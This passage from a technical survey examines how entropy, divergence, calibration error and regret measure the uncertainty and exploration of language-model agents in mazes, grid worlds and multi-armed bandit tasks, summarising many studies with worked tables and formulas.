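The scores above assume many visits to each cell, but ten runs through a maze may cross some cells ten times and others once. After one visit, the estimated policy gives a probability of 1 to the move the agent made, so the estimated entropy is zero whatever the agent's real policy is.

In two visits to a cell, the coin-tossing agent makes the same move half the time (an entropy of 0) and different moves half the time (an entropy of 1), so the expected entropy is 0.5 bits. For ten visits, the expected entropy is the average over all possible splits, weighted by their binomial probabilities. The next table gives expected values for two of the agents. Its ECE values assume a large pool of such cells, all with the same number of visits.

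| Agent | Measure | 1 visit | 2 visits | 10 visits | Many visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one best move | Entropy | 0 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2 |
| | JSD | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| | ECE | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Coin toss between two best moves | Entropy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1 |
| | JSD | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0 |
| | ECE | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Estimating the measures from few visits always biases entropy downwards and JSD upwards, but it can bias ECE in either direction. After one visit, the random agent has a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 25%, so it looks badly overconfident, while the coin-tossing agent looks perfectly calibrated.

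Statisticians have known about the bias in estimated entropy since the early work of Miller, Basharin and Harris. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) extends their results to pairs of variables. With $r$ possible actions and $n$ visits, the estimate is too low by roughly $(r-1)/(2n)$ nats, a formula that *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) also uses. Dividing by 0.693 converts this to bits. For the coin-tossing agent at ten visits, the result is 0.072 bits, close to the true shortfall of 0.077.

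The obvious correction is to add this amount back, using the number of different moves observed as $r$. Another approach estimates how much of the policy the sample has missed. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models' answers, grouped by meaning. The Good-Turing estimate of coverage is $1 - f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of groups seen exactly once in $n$ answers. The Chao-Shen estimator uses this estimate to scale down the observed frequencies, then gives more weight to groups that a sample could easily have missed. With ten answers per question, uncorrected entropy was too low on average. A modified Chao-Shen estimator came closer to a 100-sample reference in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The five models had 3.8 to 12 billion parameters.

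The corrections can give considerably different values for a single cell. If an agent goes RIGHT nine times and DOWN once, the uncorrected entropy is 0.47 bits. The first correction raises it to 0.54 and the Chao-Shen estimator to 0.76. For a cell with one visit, the first correction adds nothing because only one move has appeared, and the Chao-Shen estimator is undefined because the estimated coverage is zero.

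JSD has similar corrections. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023), a study of word frequencies, derives a bias that depends on sample size. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) corrects the bias by resampling the observed data and measuring how far the estimate shifts. Resampling a single visit always returns the same move, so this correction is also zero.

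The standard corrections for ECE address a different source of noise, the fluctuating accuracy of bins that contain few predictions. *V-ECE* notes that this fluctuation makes the estimate positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. According to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025), the estimate shrinks as data accumulate, and the bias is worse for better-calibrated models. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes estimators that subtract the expected noise. These methods all take the confidence values as given, but action-frequency confidence is itself an estimate. A million cells with one visit each would still give the random agent an ECE of 0.75.

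Splitting the runs doesn't solve this either. An evaluator could take the frequencies from five runs and score the moves from the other five, so that no move contributes to its own confidence. The random agent's ECE would still be about 0.16, which is higher than the 0.12 from using all ten runs, because frequencies from five visits are noisier.

A minimum visit count removes the worst cases but changes which cells the evaluator studies. With ten runs per maze, a threshold of ten visits keeps mainly the start and the cells that almost every run crosses. It drops most of the cells the agent reached by mistake, where it may behave worst.

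Sampling repeatedly from fixed cells is better than playing out runs. The evaluator chooses the cells in advance, places the agent in each one and asks for a move many times. This suits the maze experiments because the prompt contains the current maze and no history. Reducing the entropy bias below 0.01 bits takes about 70 samples per cell for the coin-tossing agent and about 220 for the random one. The evaluator can then use the same cells and sample sizes for every agent, so differences in visit counts no longer affect the comparison.

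### Which maze trends could be artefacts

Neither problem explains why accuracy falls as size and density increase. Accuracy counts every optimal move as correct, and a small number of visits makes it noisier but does not bias it.

Entropy and JSD are more vulnerable to having few visits per cell, which lowers measured entropy and raises measured JSD. If an agent made the same wrong move 20% of the time in every maze, and larger mazes reduced its visits from many to one per cell, its measured entropy would fall from 0.72 bits to zero and its JSD would rise from 0.11 to 0.20 bits. The published entropy rose with maze size. The average number of visits per cell probably fell in larger mazes, because the same ten runs covered more ground. If so, the true rise in entropy was steeper than the measured one, and part of the rise in JSD may be an artefact.

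The direction of density's effect on measured entropy is harder to predict. In an open room, an agent that mixes equally good moves spreads its runs over many cells, so each cell gets few visits. Walls force more runs through the same cells, which would raise measured entropy even if the agent's policy stayed the same. But wrong turns in a dense maze lead to cells that only one or two runs reach, which would lower it. In either case, visit counts alone cannot explain why entropy and JSD rose together.

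The effect of ties is opposite to the density trends, because ties become rarer as walls are added, but they could contribute slightly to the size trends. In an empty square room with $n$ cells to a side, the share of cells with two best moves is $(n-1)/(n+1)$, or 75% for a side of 7 and 87.5% for a side of 15. For a perfect agent that always breaks ties the same way, increasing the side from 7 to 15 would raise the mean JSD by 0.04 bits if all cells counted equally. Only one of the six densities was an empty room, so the effect on the published averages is probably small.

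In open rooms, every move was optimal, so ECE is 1 minus the average confidence, which is measured by action frequency. An ECE of 0.15 or less therefore means that the average action frequency was at least 0.85. Either GPT-OSS-20B usually repeated its choice between equally good moves, or many cells had too few visits to show that it varied its moves. In the densest mazes, few visits cannot be the main reason for the low ECE. If every cell had a single visit, every confidence would be 1 and the ECE would equal the error rate of one third, far above the published value.

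### Errors with different costs

Another problem remains even with unlimited visits and no ties. Suppose an agent in a maze takes the wrong branch 10% of the time at each of two forks. The goal is worth 100 points and each move costs one. At the first fork, the wrong branch is two moves longer. At the second, the correct branch reaches the goal in ten moves, while the wrong branch leads to a pit that ends the run after one move.

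| Fork | Entropy (bits) | JSD (bits) | Value lost by an error | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.47 | 0.052 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Pit | 0.47 | 0.052 | 91 | 9.1 |

At the second fork, the right branch is worth $100 - 10 = 90$ points and the wrong one $-1$, so taking the wrong branch has a regret of 91. Expected regret is 45 times as high as at the first fork, but neither JSD nor entropy reflects this difference.

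An evaluator can weight each error by the value it loses:

$$R(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\bigl[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)\bigr],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best achievable expected return from state $s$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ and then playing optimally. Equally good moves have zero regret, so ties need no special treatment. Few visits do not bias the average, but they can hide a rare disaster. With an error rate of 10%, ten visits to the second fork contain no error at all 35% of the time.

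Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, used this measure in 60 small decision problems about time travel. An agent can read records about the past and then travel back, usually to make a single change. Reading is harmless under one of two rules, but under the other, whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading the wrong record may block the change it needs. In one story, a dance can take place only if a dragon head was on the van, and looking at a photo of the storage corner first lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30%. An exact solver calculates the value of every possible step.

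Half of the problems contain a record that the agent should leave unread under the second rule. In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read it in 41% of runs when reading was harmless and in 56% when it was not. This increase was moderate, but the success rate fell from 94% to 67%. Optimal play under the second rule succeeds 91% of the time. For Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, at least 97% of the regret under that rule came from reading records, so reading was the behaviour to correct. When Zhang added to every record a general reminder that reading it could make some changes impossible, Sonnet's reading rate fell to 1%, Haiku's from 28% to 3% and Luna's from 39% to 6%.

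Regret also does not count harmless oddities as errors. After a record had blocked the change Sonnet needed, Sonnet still attempted that change in 39% of cases, usually adding that it would fail. No plan could succeed by then, so all plans were equally good and the attempt added no regret. JSD from an even split over the plans would have penalised Sonnet for settling on any one of them.

Regret has drawbacks too. The evaluator needs the value of every available action, which an exact solver can provide only in small problems. The evaluator also has to decide how bad failure is. If the goal in the maze were worth 1,000 points instead of 100, the expected regret at the pit would rise from 9.1 to 99.1 without any change in the agent's behaviour.

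Dividing regret by the difference in value between the best and worst actions makes it comparable across tasks with different scales. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) does this for decisions in 324 three-stage scenarios and reports the result beside accuracy. But when there are only two actions, an error always has a normalised regret of 1, so the detour and the pit would both score 0.1, the error rate, and telling them apart would require the raw values.

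Calibration error can also be out of proportion to the loss it causes. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.4 to events that happen 20% of the time and 0.6 to events that happen 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.2. Someone who acts whenever the probability exceeds 0.5 still makes the right choice in both cases, but someone who requires a probability of 0.7 never acts, even on the events that happen 80% of the time. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) therefore defines calibration error as the largest payoff gain that a decision maker could get from correcting the forecasts, across all decision problems with bounded payoffs.

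### A calibration error for sequence models

Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Enhanced Decision Maker*, proposed a measure specifically for agents, the Expected Agent Calibration Error. They studied sequence models that learn from recorded runs without interacting with the environment, including Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from past states and actions and a target return. They proved that the measure is related to the distance between state-action marginal distributions, which record how often each combination of state and action occurs over whole runs. To reduce this distance, they gave the models histograms of their input features, and they reported that this improved calibration in Decision Transformer and two related models, Decision ConvFormer and Decision Mamba.

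A distance between marginal distributions reflects how often the agent visits each cell and where its choices lead. Arghal's average JSD over visited cells leaves both out, because it compares only the choices within each cell and gives a cell with one visit the same weight as the start of the maze. At the detour, suppose the right branch takes three moves to the point where the branches meet and the wrong one takes five. A 10% error rate removes 0.3 expected moves from the right branch and adds 0.5 to the wrong one, a total difference of 0.8. At the pit, it removes 1.0 expected move from the remaining route and adds 0.1, a total of 1.1.

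The pit therefore scores higher, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of 45. The distance depends on how much of the run changes, not on how much value is lost. Ties are still a problem because two perfect agents that take different shortest routes visit different cells.

Decision Transformer also allows a more direct comparison, between the return a user requests and the return the model achieves. *Double Check My Desired Return* (2025) tested how closely the two match. Across a wide range of targets in a simulated hopping task, the paper's own method, Doctor, matched the requested return more closely than Decision Transformer did. A close match shows that an agent can control how well it performs, which it may be able to do without being able to reach the highest return.

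## Action choice during reasoning in a key-and-door grid world

Once a model has reasoned, the token that names its action has a probability close to 1, so Arghal and colleagues used action frequencies instead of token probabilities. In January 2026, Yaldiz and colleagues measured this effect for answers to common-sense questions and for a moderation task in which the model labels a message safe or unsafe. They sampled 64 answers per question from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model and the task, 94.6% to 99.9% of the answers had a token probability above 0.99.

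They then replaced the model's reasoning about one question with its reasoning about another question, for which it had reached a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability near 1. The token's probability can therefore be high even when the reasoning before it is about a different question.

With such values, ECE nearly equals the error rate. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of maths word problems. Qwen3-4B had error rates of 6.2%, 29.9% and 5.7% on the three sets, and the ECE of its answer tokens was 0.062, 0.298 and 0.057. Averaging the probabilities of all tokens in the response, including the reasoning, gave a lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and problem set, because responses that ended in a wrong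 answer contained slightly less probable tokens before it. Rescaling the answer-token confidence also helped, but a correction fitted on one set of problems did not always work on another. For Llama 3.1 8B, a correction fitted on an easier set lowered the ECE on the hard problems by 0.209, but one fitted on the hard problems raised the ECE on the easier set by 0.189.

The token probabilities may still rank actions usefully, even when all of them are too high. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-80B on simulated household tasks and computed the entropy of the tokens in each action after the model had reasoned. This entropy separated correct from incorrect steps with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.60 for the entropy of the reasoning text. GPT-5.2 judged which of the 2,411 steps were correct, so both figures depend on its judgement. The actions in these tasks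 are short phrases, which can vary more than a single word like RIGHT.

### Interrupting the model

Okcu and colleagues looked for the model's choice of action while it was still reasoning. In their October 2026 experiment, GPT-OSS-20B moved through a 9-by-9 grid where it had to fetch a key to get past a locked door. They cut off its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, usually 20 tokens apart, added a fixed text that forced an answer, and recorded the probabilities of the four moves as the policy at that point. They collected 98,310 of these policies from 1,276 decisions.

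The move that the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. Over the same period, the entropy of the forced choice fell from about 1.3 bits to 0.2. The early preferences partly reflected a bias toward RIGHT. Before any reasoning, the model gave RIGHT a probability of 0.66 when it eventually chose RIGHT, but gave UP and DOWN only 0.14 each when it eventually chose those moves.

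Okcu and colleagues define the point of commitment as the earliest interruption after which the preferred move no longer changes. The median point of commitment was 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text contained an explicit conclusion, the preferred move had almost always settled before that conclusion, by a median of 523 tokens.

An evaluator can identify this point only in hindsight. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the model switched at least once more in 8.9% of cases.

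Across all interruptions, the preferred move was optimal 76.7% of the time. This figure pools early and late stages, so the gap between it and the final 0.92 is not a calibration error. In a smaller sample of 46 decisions, the preferred move changed from suboptimal to optimal 182 times during reasoning and from optimal to suboptimal 161 times, so any one of these changes was only slightly more likely to help than to harm. The difference of 21 still matters because, if the counts include every change, 21 more of the 46 decisions ended on an optimal move than began on one.

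To test whether the text of the reasoning drives the choice, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the prompt. The effect is weaker than in the Qwen3 experiment, perhaps because the borrowed reasoning was cut off no later than 90% of the way through.

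When a single added sentence claimed that the second most likely move was correct, the model always switched to that move if the eventual move had a probability below 0.7. At 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases overall. The probability of a forced choice therefore indicates how firm the model's preference is at that moment, whereas the probability of the final action token no longer does.

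### Early and late commitment

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to questions with a single answer. They interrupted three models after every sentence of their reasoning on maths, logic and science problems. GPT-OSS-20B settled on its answer after 43% to 68% of the reasoning, depending on the problem set, which is close to the grid-world result. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 often settled after 13% to 23%.

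Scalena and colleagues found a much sharper transition than the one in the grid world, where the preference strengthened gradually. For GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump in confidence after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Averaging could explain some of the difference, since many sudden jumps at different times combine into a smooth curve, but it cannot explain why the preference in the grid world changed six times in an average decision. The selection of cases also contributed to the difference. Scalena and colleagues kept only problems that the model could not solve without reasoning and in which reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5, which favours large jumps.

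Models can commit to an answer later when the problem is harder. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B were forced to answer before they finished reasoning, their answers to general-knowledge questions matched their final answers early on. Their forced answers to graduate-level science questions started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. The grid-world decisions fit this pattern if longer reasoning is a sign of a harder decision, since the median commitment came 32% of the way through the trace in the shortest quarter of traces and 60% in the longest. But Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model affected the timing more than the difficulty of the problems did, so a difference in timing between two models is weak evidence of which task was harder.

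### Splitting regret in two

To separate poor choices from uncertainty about the state, Okcu and colleagues calculate regret over all the states the agent might be in, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to being in cell X and 0.4 to being in cell Y. Going UP is worth 10 points in X and 0 in Y, and going RIGHT is worth 0 in X and 10 in Y. UP therefore has an expected value of 6 and RIGHT an expected value of 4. If the agent could find out which cell it was in before moving, it would always get 10.

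If the agent goes RIGHT, it loses 2 points compared with the best move under its own belief. This is the belief-action gap, $R$. Even the best move falls 4 points short of what the agent would get if it knew its position. This is the value of perfect state information, $I$. The expected regret is their sum, 6 points:

$$\underbrace{10-4}_{\text{expected regret}} = \underbrace{6-4}_{R} + \underbrace{10-6}_{I}.$$

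In general, with $b(s)$ as the probability that the agent gives to state $s$, $V(s,a)$ as the value of the state that action $a$ leads to, and $a_t$ as the action taken,

$$R = \max_a \sum_s b(s)V(s,a) - \sum_s b(s)V(s,a_t),$$

$$I = \sum_s b(s)\max_a V(s,a) - \max_a \sum_s b(s)V(s,a).$$

The next table keeps the move fixed and changes only the belief.

| Belief in X and Y | Belief entropy (bits) | Gap $R$ for RIGHT | Value of information $I$ | Expected regret |
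|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.97 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that always goes RIGHT has an action entropy of zero in every row, while its belief entropy rises and its gap falls to zero. The gap is zero in the last row only because the agent has no reason to prefer either move. If the agent is really in Y, RIGHT is the correct move in all three rows, but the gap doesn't reflect this because it measures whether an action fits the agent's belief, not whether the action is good.

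### Regret and belief before and after reasoning

A language model's beliefs and values cannot be observed directly, so Okcu and colleagues estimated both from its activations. They trained probes to decode the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. For the values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent values from its choices. They fitted one value model to GPT-OSS-20B's moves when it was forced to answer without reasoning, and another to its moves after reasoning.

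The results cover 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. The last two columns cover only the 762 decisions in states that were not in the probes' training data.

| | All, before | All, after | Unseen states, before | Unseen states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
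| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs had become vaguer. Its forced choices had narrowed almost to a single move. Action entropy therefore fell while belief entropy rose, and neither indicated whether the move was right. An evaluator who took low action entropy as a sign that the agent knew where it was would have been wrong here.

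The fall in the gap is weaker evidence of better decisions than it looks. The example shows that a vaguer belief can shrink the gap without changing behaviour. Half of the fall was matched by a rise in the value of information, and in the unseen states the expected regret hardly fell. The two value models may also be on different scales, because Okcu and colleagues fitted them separately.

The value models learned from the agent's own moves, so they can learn its mistakes too. If an agent always took the same wrong turn, the model could learn to assign a high value to the cell that turn leads to, and the gap would be small. The models were also only modestly accurate. On states held out from training, they predicted 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. In a separate test in a grid with four rooms, the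 same kind of model reached 45.4% on the agent's moves but 96.0% when it was trained to predict optimal moves. The activations contained enough information to work out the best move, but predicted the agent's actual move poorly.

The rise in belief entropy is hard to interpret because the probes became less accurate after reasoning. In unseen states, their accuracy for the key fell from 100% to 89.5%. They placed the agent in exactly the right cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The model may have become less sure of its position, or its last activations may have held less information about its position because they come just before it names its move. Okcu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right both before and after reasoning. The gap still fell and the entropy still rose, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation,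 because a probe can name the right cell and still spread its probability more widely.

Okcu and colleagues also asked GPT-OSS-20B directly about the walls around it, the key and the door at many points in its reasoning. The entropy of its answers fell from 0.392 bits before commitment to 0.336 bits afterwards, whereas the decoded beliefs became more spread out during reasoning. These results don't contradict each other, because they cover different facts and different stages, and the questions covered only 45 decisions. But they show that "belief entropy" depends heavily on how an evaluator obtains the belief.

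The accuracy of the answers rose only from 82.8% to 83.0%. Corrected beliefs rarely explained changes in the preferred move, since only 14 of the 682 changes coincided with any change in whether the answers were right. In three other decisions, the model correctly said that a direction was blocked but went that way anyway.

These results all come from one model in one fixed layout with 39 cells the agent could enter, so they don't show how the gap or the point of commitment changes as a maze gets larger or denser.

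### Token confidence after reinforcement learning

Training could in principle teach a model to lower the probability of its decision token when the reasoning is doubtful. Yaldiz and colleagues tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning does this. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

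The ECE fell in all 12 combinations of three Qwen3 models and four question sets, but mainly because the models made fewer mistakes, as in the earlier example of Qwen3-1.7B. Their confidence did not change. Yaldiz and colleagues explain that if nearly every sampled answer has a probability above 0.99, there are no cautious answers to reinforce.

Models trained to give the correct answer without reasoning were much better calibrated. Their ECE ranged from 3.5 to 11.9 points, compared with 4.9 to 24.4 after reinforcement learning, though their accuracy was about three points lower on average. Without reasoning, the action is not yet decided when the model reaches the decision token, so the token's probability can reflect uncertainty.

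Yaldiz and colleagues then added a separate training target for the decision token, which was full confidence after a correct answer and an even spread over all the options after a wrong one. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this lowered the ECE in all 12 combinations, and accuracy stayed within three points. For Qwen3-8B on a set of science questions, the ECE fell from 4.9 points to 1.8. They chose the best version of each model on the test data, so all the methods' scores are somewhat optimistic.

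Reinforcement learning can also make calibration worse when confidence has room to rise. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) derived confidence from the probability of the whole response instead of the decision token. When they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its average confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model became more accurate. To fix this, they had the model state its confidence after answering and rewarded that number separately from the answer. Across five sets of maths problems, this reduced ECE from 0.435 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as ordinary GRPO.

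## Bandit tasks and settling too early

An agent that can see a whole maze can work out the best move without trying the others, but in many other tasks it learns how good an action is only by taking it. The simplest example is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms. Each arm gives random rewards with a fixed average that the agent does not know, and the agent sees only the reward from the arm it chose. Evaluators calculate regret from the arms' average rewards and add it up over all rounds.

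A good agent explores first and settles on one arm later. An agent that always takes the arm with the best record so far may drop the best arm after an unlucky start and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. But if it keeps trying every arm equally often, it will find the best one and rarely use it.

### Exploration with and without randomness

The Upper Confidence Bound algorithm (UCB) gives each arm a score and takes the arm with the highest one:

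$$\text{score}(a) = \hat\mu_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average payoff so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $t$ is the number of rounds played. The square-root term is a bonus for arms with few tries, and the constant $C$ sets its size. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses $C = 0.5$.

Thompson sampling explores by randomising. It keeps a probability distribution over the average payoff of each arm, draws one value from each distribution and takes the arm with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is the best, given the evidence.

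Suppose slot machine A has paid out in 12 of 20 rounds and machine B in 2 of 4. With $C = 0.5$, the UCB scores are 0.80 for A and 0.95 for B, so UCB takes B. Thompson sampling, if it starts by treating all payout rates as equally likely, takes B with probability 0.35. After 200 rounds, A might have paid out 96 times in 160 and B 16 times in 40. UCB would then take A, and Thompson sampling would take B with probability about 0.01. The table also includes the Greedy algorithm, which always takes the machine with the best average so far, and an agent that chooses at random.

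| Agent | Choice after 24 rounds | Entropy (bits) | Choice after 200 rounds | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | A | 0 | A | 0 |
| UCB | B | 0 | A | 0 |
| Thompson sampling | A 65%, B 35% | 0.93 | A 99%, B 1% | 0.09 |
| Random | A 50%, B 50% | 1 | A 50%, B 50% | 1 |

Apart from ties, UCB is deterministic given the history, so its policy entropy is zero. Greedy also has zero entropy, but it does not explore. UCB explores because its choice changes as the history grows, and entropy measured after a single history cannot capture that. Being predictable does not hurt a deterministic algorithm here, because a slot machine, unlike a poker opponent, does not exploit predictable play.

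Pooling the choices from a whole run doesn't solve the problem. An agent that took A 160 times and B 40 times has a pooled entropy of 0.72 bits, even if it tried B only in the last 40 rounds, when information about B was of little use.

JSD does no better. After 24 rounds, Thompson sampling's policy is 0.45 bits from UCB's and only 0.20 bits from Greedy's. With Thompson sampling as the reference policy, Greedy, which never explores, would score better than UCB.

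The right amount of exploration also depends on how many rounds are left. After the first 24 rounds, the expected payout rates are 0.59 for A and 0.50 for B, so choosing B gives up 0.09 wins on average. In the last round, this loss has no benefit because there are no later rounds in which to use what B reveals. Knowing for certain which machine is better would add about 0.05 wins per round, or up to 10 wins over 200 rounds. With that many rounds left, a few more tries of B give up little by comparison. Neither UCB nor Thompson sampling takes the number of remaining rounds into account, so their behaviour is not an ideal target near the end of a run.

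### Suffix failures and uniform-like failures

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit tasks in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). In their main task, one of five arms paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%, and each run lasted 100 rounds. They combined 32 prompt designs with different temperatures. The designs varied in whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore, whether it listed every past round or only each arm's average, and whether the model reasoned before answering.

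Most set-ups produced suffix failures, in which the agent never takes the best arm again after some early point. Krishnamurthy and colleagues measured these by counting the runs in which the agent never took the best arm in the second half. A few set-ups instead produced uniform-like failures, in which the agent keeps spreading its choices over all the arms. To detect these, they multiplied the share of rounds spent on the least-used arm by the number of arms, so that 1 means perfectly even choices.

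The table shows some of the results for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. On the reward scale, 0 is the expected reward from always choosing a worse arm, and 1 is the expected reward from always choosing the best arm.

| Agent | Source of randomness | Suffix failures | Evenness | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | None | 2% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | Random draws | 1% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
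| Greedy | None | 48% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | None (temperature 0) | 50% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | Temperature 1 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | Model returns a distribution over arms | 0% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, best prompt | None (temperature 0) | 0% | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The best prompt combined a hint to explore, a summary of each arm's results and a repeated instruction to reason. Only this set-up avoided both failures, and it ran at temperature 0, which makes the model's choices deterministic. Six of the ten GPT-4 set-ups, including this one, had no source of randomness, so their policy entropy was essentially zero, but their suffix failure rates ranged from 0% to 70%. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a distribution over the arms and drew from it, the suffix failures disappeared, but the agent failed to settle.

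Each GPT-4 figure comes from only ten runs, so the difference between 50% and 40% means little. The researchers therefore repeated the best set-up with 40 runs of 200 rounds and found a suffix failure rate of 3%. When they replaced the summary with the full list of past rounds, the rate rose to 12%.

Reward over 100 rounds was misleading. GPT-4 had a higher median reward with the basic prompt than with the best prompt, although with the basic prompt it abandoned the best arm in half the runs. In the other runs it happened to find the best arm early and stayed with it. Over 500 rounds the basic prompt fell far behind both UCB and Thompson sampling, as the suffix failures had suggested. Regret measures how much reward the agent loses, but it needs long runs or many of them. Counting suffix failures can reveal the problem earlier, but the count cannot detect uniform-like failures, so the evaluator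 has to check for those separately.

Single choices were hard to interpret, even when compared with those of a known algorithm. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, UCB and Thompson sampling the same 30-round histories and recorded the next choice each made. UCB chose the least-tried arm in 46% of cases when the history came from random play, but only 9% when it came from UCB. Two GPT-3.5 set-ups that failed over whole runs fell within the range of UCB and Thompson sampling on this test.

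### A fast drop in entropy

Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, measured how entropy changes during a run. Their agent, Mixtral-8x7B, chose between two buttons whose payoffs varied with a standard deviation of 10. In each round, the researchers sampled 25 responses from the model given the same history and calculated the entropy of the chosen actions.

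Entropy fell quickly whether the average payoffs were 95 and 105, 99 and 101, or both 100. For the difference between the averages to be twice its standard error, an agent has to press each button about 8 times in the first case and about 200 times in the second. Mixtral usually settled on one button after a few rounds in both cases, and with averages of 99 and 101 it often settled on the worse one. When the averages were equal, settling early didn't lower its expected payoff, but a few rounds were too few to show that they were equal.

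The drop in entropy is good evidence of overconfidence here because Mixtral had so little data when it happened. A similar drop after several hundred rounds could be the right response to the evidence.

Raising the temperature barely changed the agent's commitment to one button. Temperature acts on individual tokens, so it can vary the wording of the reasoning without changing the action. Rahn and colleagues showed this by completing partial responses 20 times each. Early in a run, individual words in the reasoning could change which button the model chose, but by round 17 of their example, the reasoning no longer affected the choice. Raising the temperature further eventually produced text that named no valid action.

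They therefore changed the model's activations directly, a method they call entropic activation steering. From recorded runs they took the activation $z_t^k$ at the end of the prompt in round $t$ of run $k$, together with the entropy $h_t^k$ of the actions that followed. They then computed an entropy-weighted average:

$$u = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k}\sum_{t} h_t^k\,\bigl(z_t^k - \bar z^k\bigr),$$

where $\bar z^k$ is the average activation in run $k$ and $Z$ is a normalising constant. The resulting vector points towards the activations that preceded more varied choices. In new runs, they added it to the activations in one layer at every token the model generated.

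This raised action entropy well beyond what changing the temperature could achieve, and the model's written reasoning expressed less certainty and focused more on gathering information. The vector also worked when the same kind of bandit was presented in a different story. These results suggest that the model represents its uncertainty about what to do, but higher entropy alone does not show that it explores well, since an agent that acts uniformly at random has the highest entropy.

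Temperature made more difference in *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026). In runs of 500 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, had suffix failures in 85% to 90% of runs at temperatures from 0 to 1, and in none at 1.5. Its regret fell from 87 at temperature 1 to 35 at 1.5, still higher than Thompson sampling's 26 and UCB's 18. The extra randomness got the agent to try the best arm but then kept it from using that arm consistently. Gurjar and colleagues reduced regret to 29, also without suffix failures, by having the model list several possible actions, scoring them by their token probabilities and sampling from the list less and less randomly as the run went on.

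### Greediness, repetition and the failure to act on a calculation

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) studied why Gemma 2 models from 2024 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters explore poorly. They ran each model on 64 bandits for 50 rounds. With ten arms and written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models tried few new arms after the first ten rounds because they kept returning to the best arm they had already found. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried only 45%.

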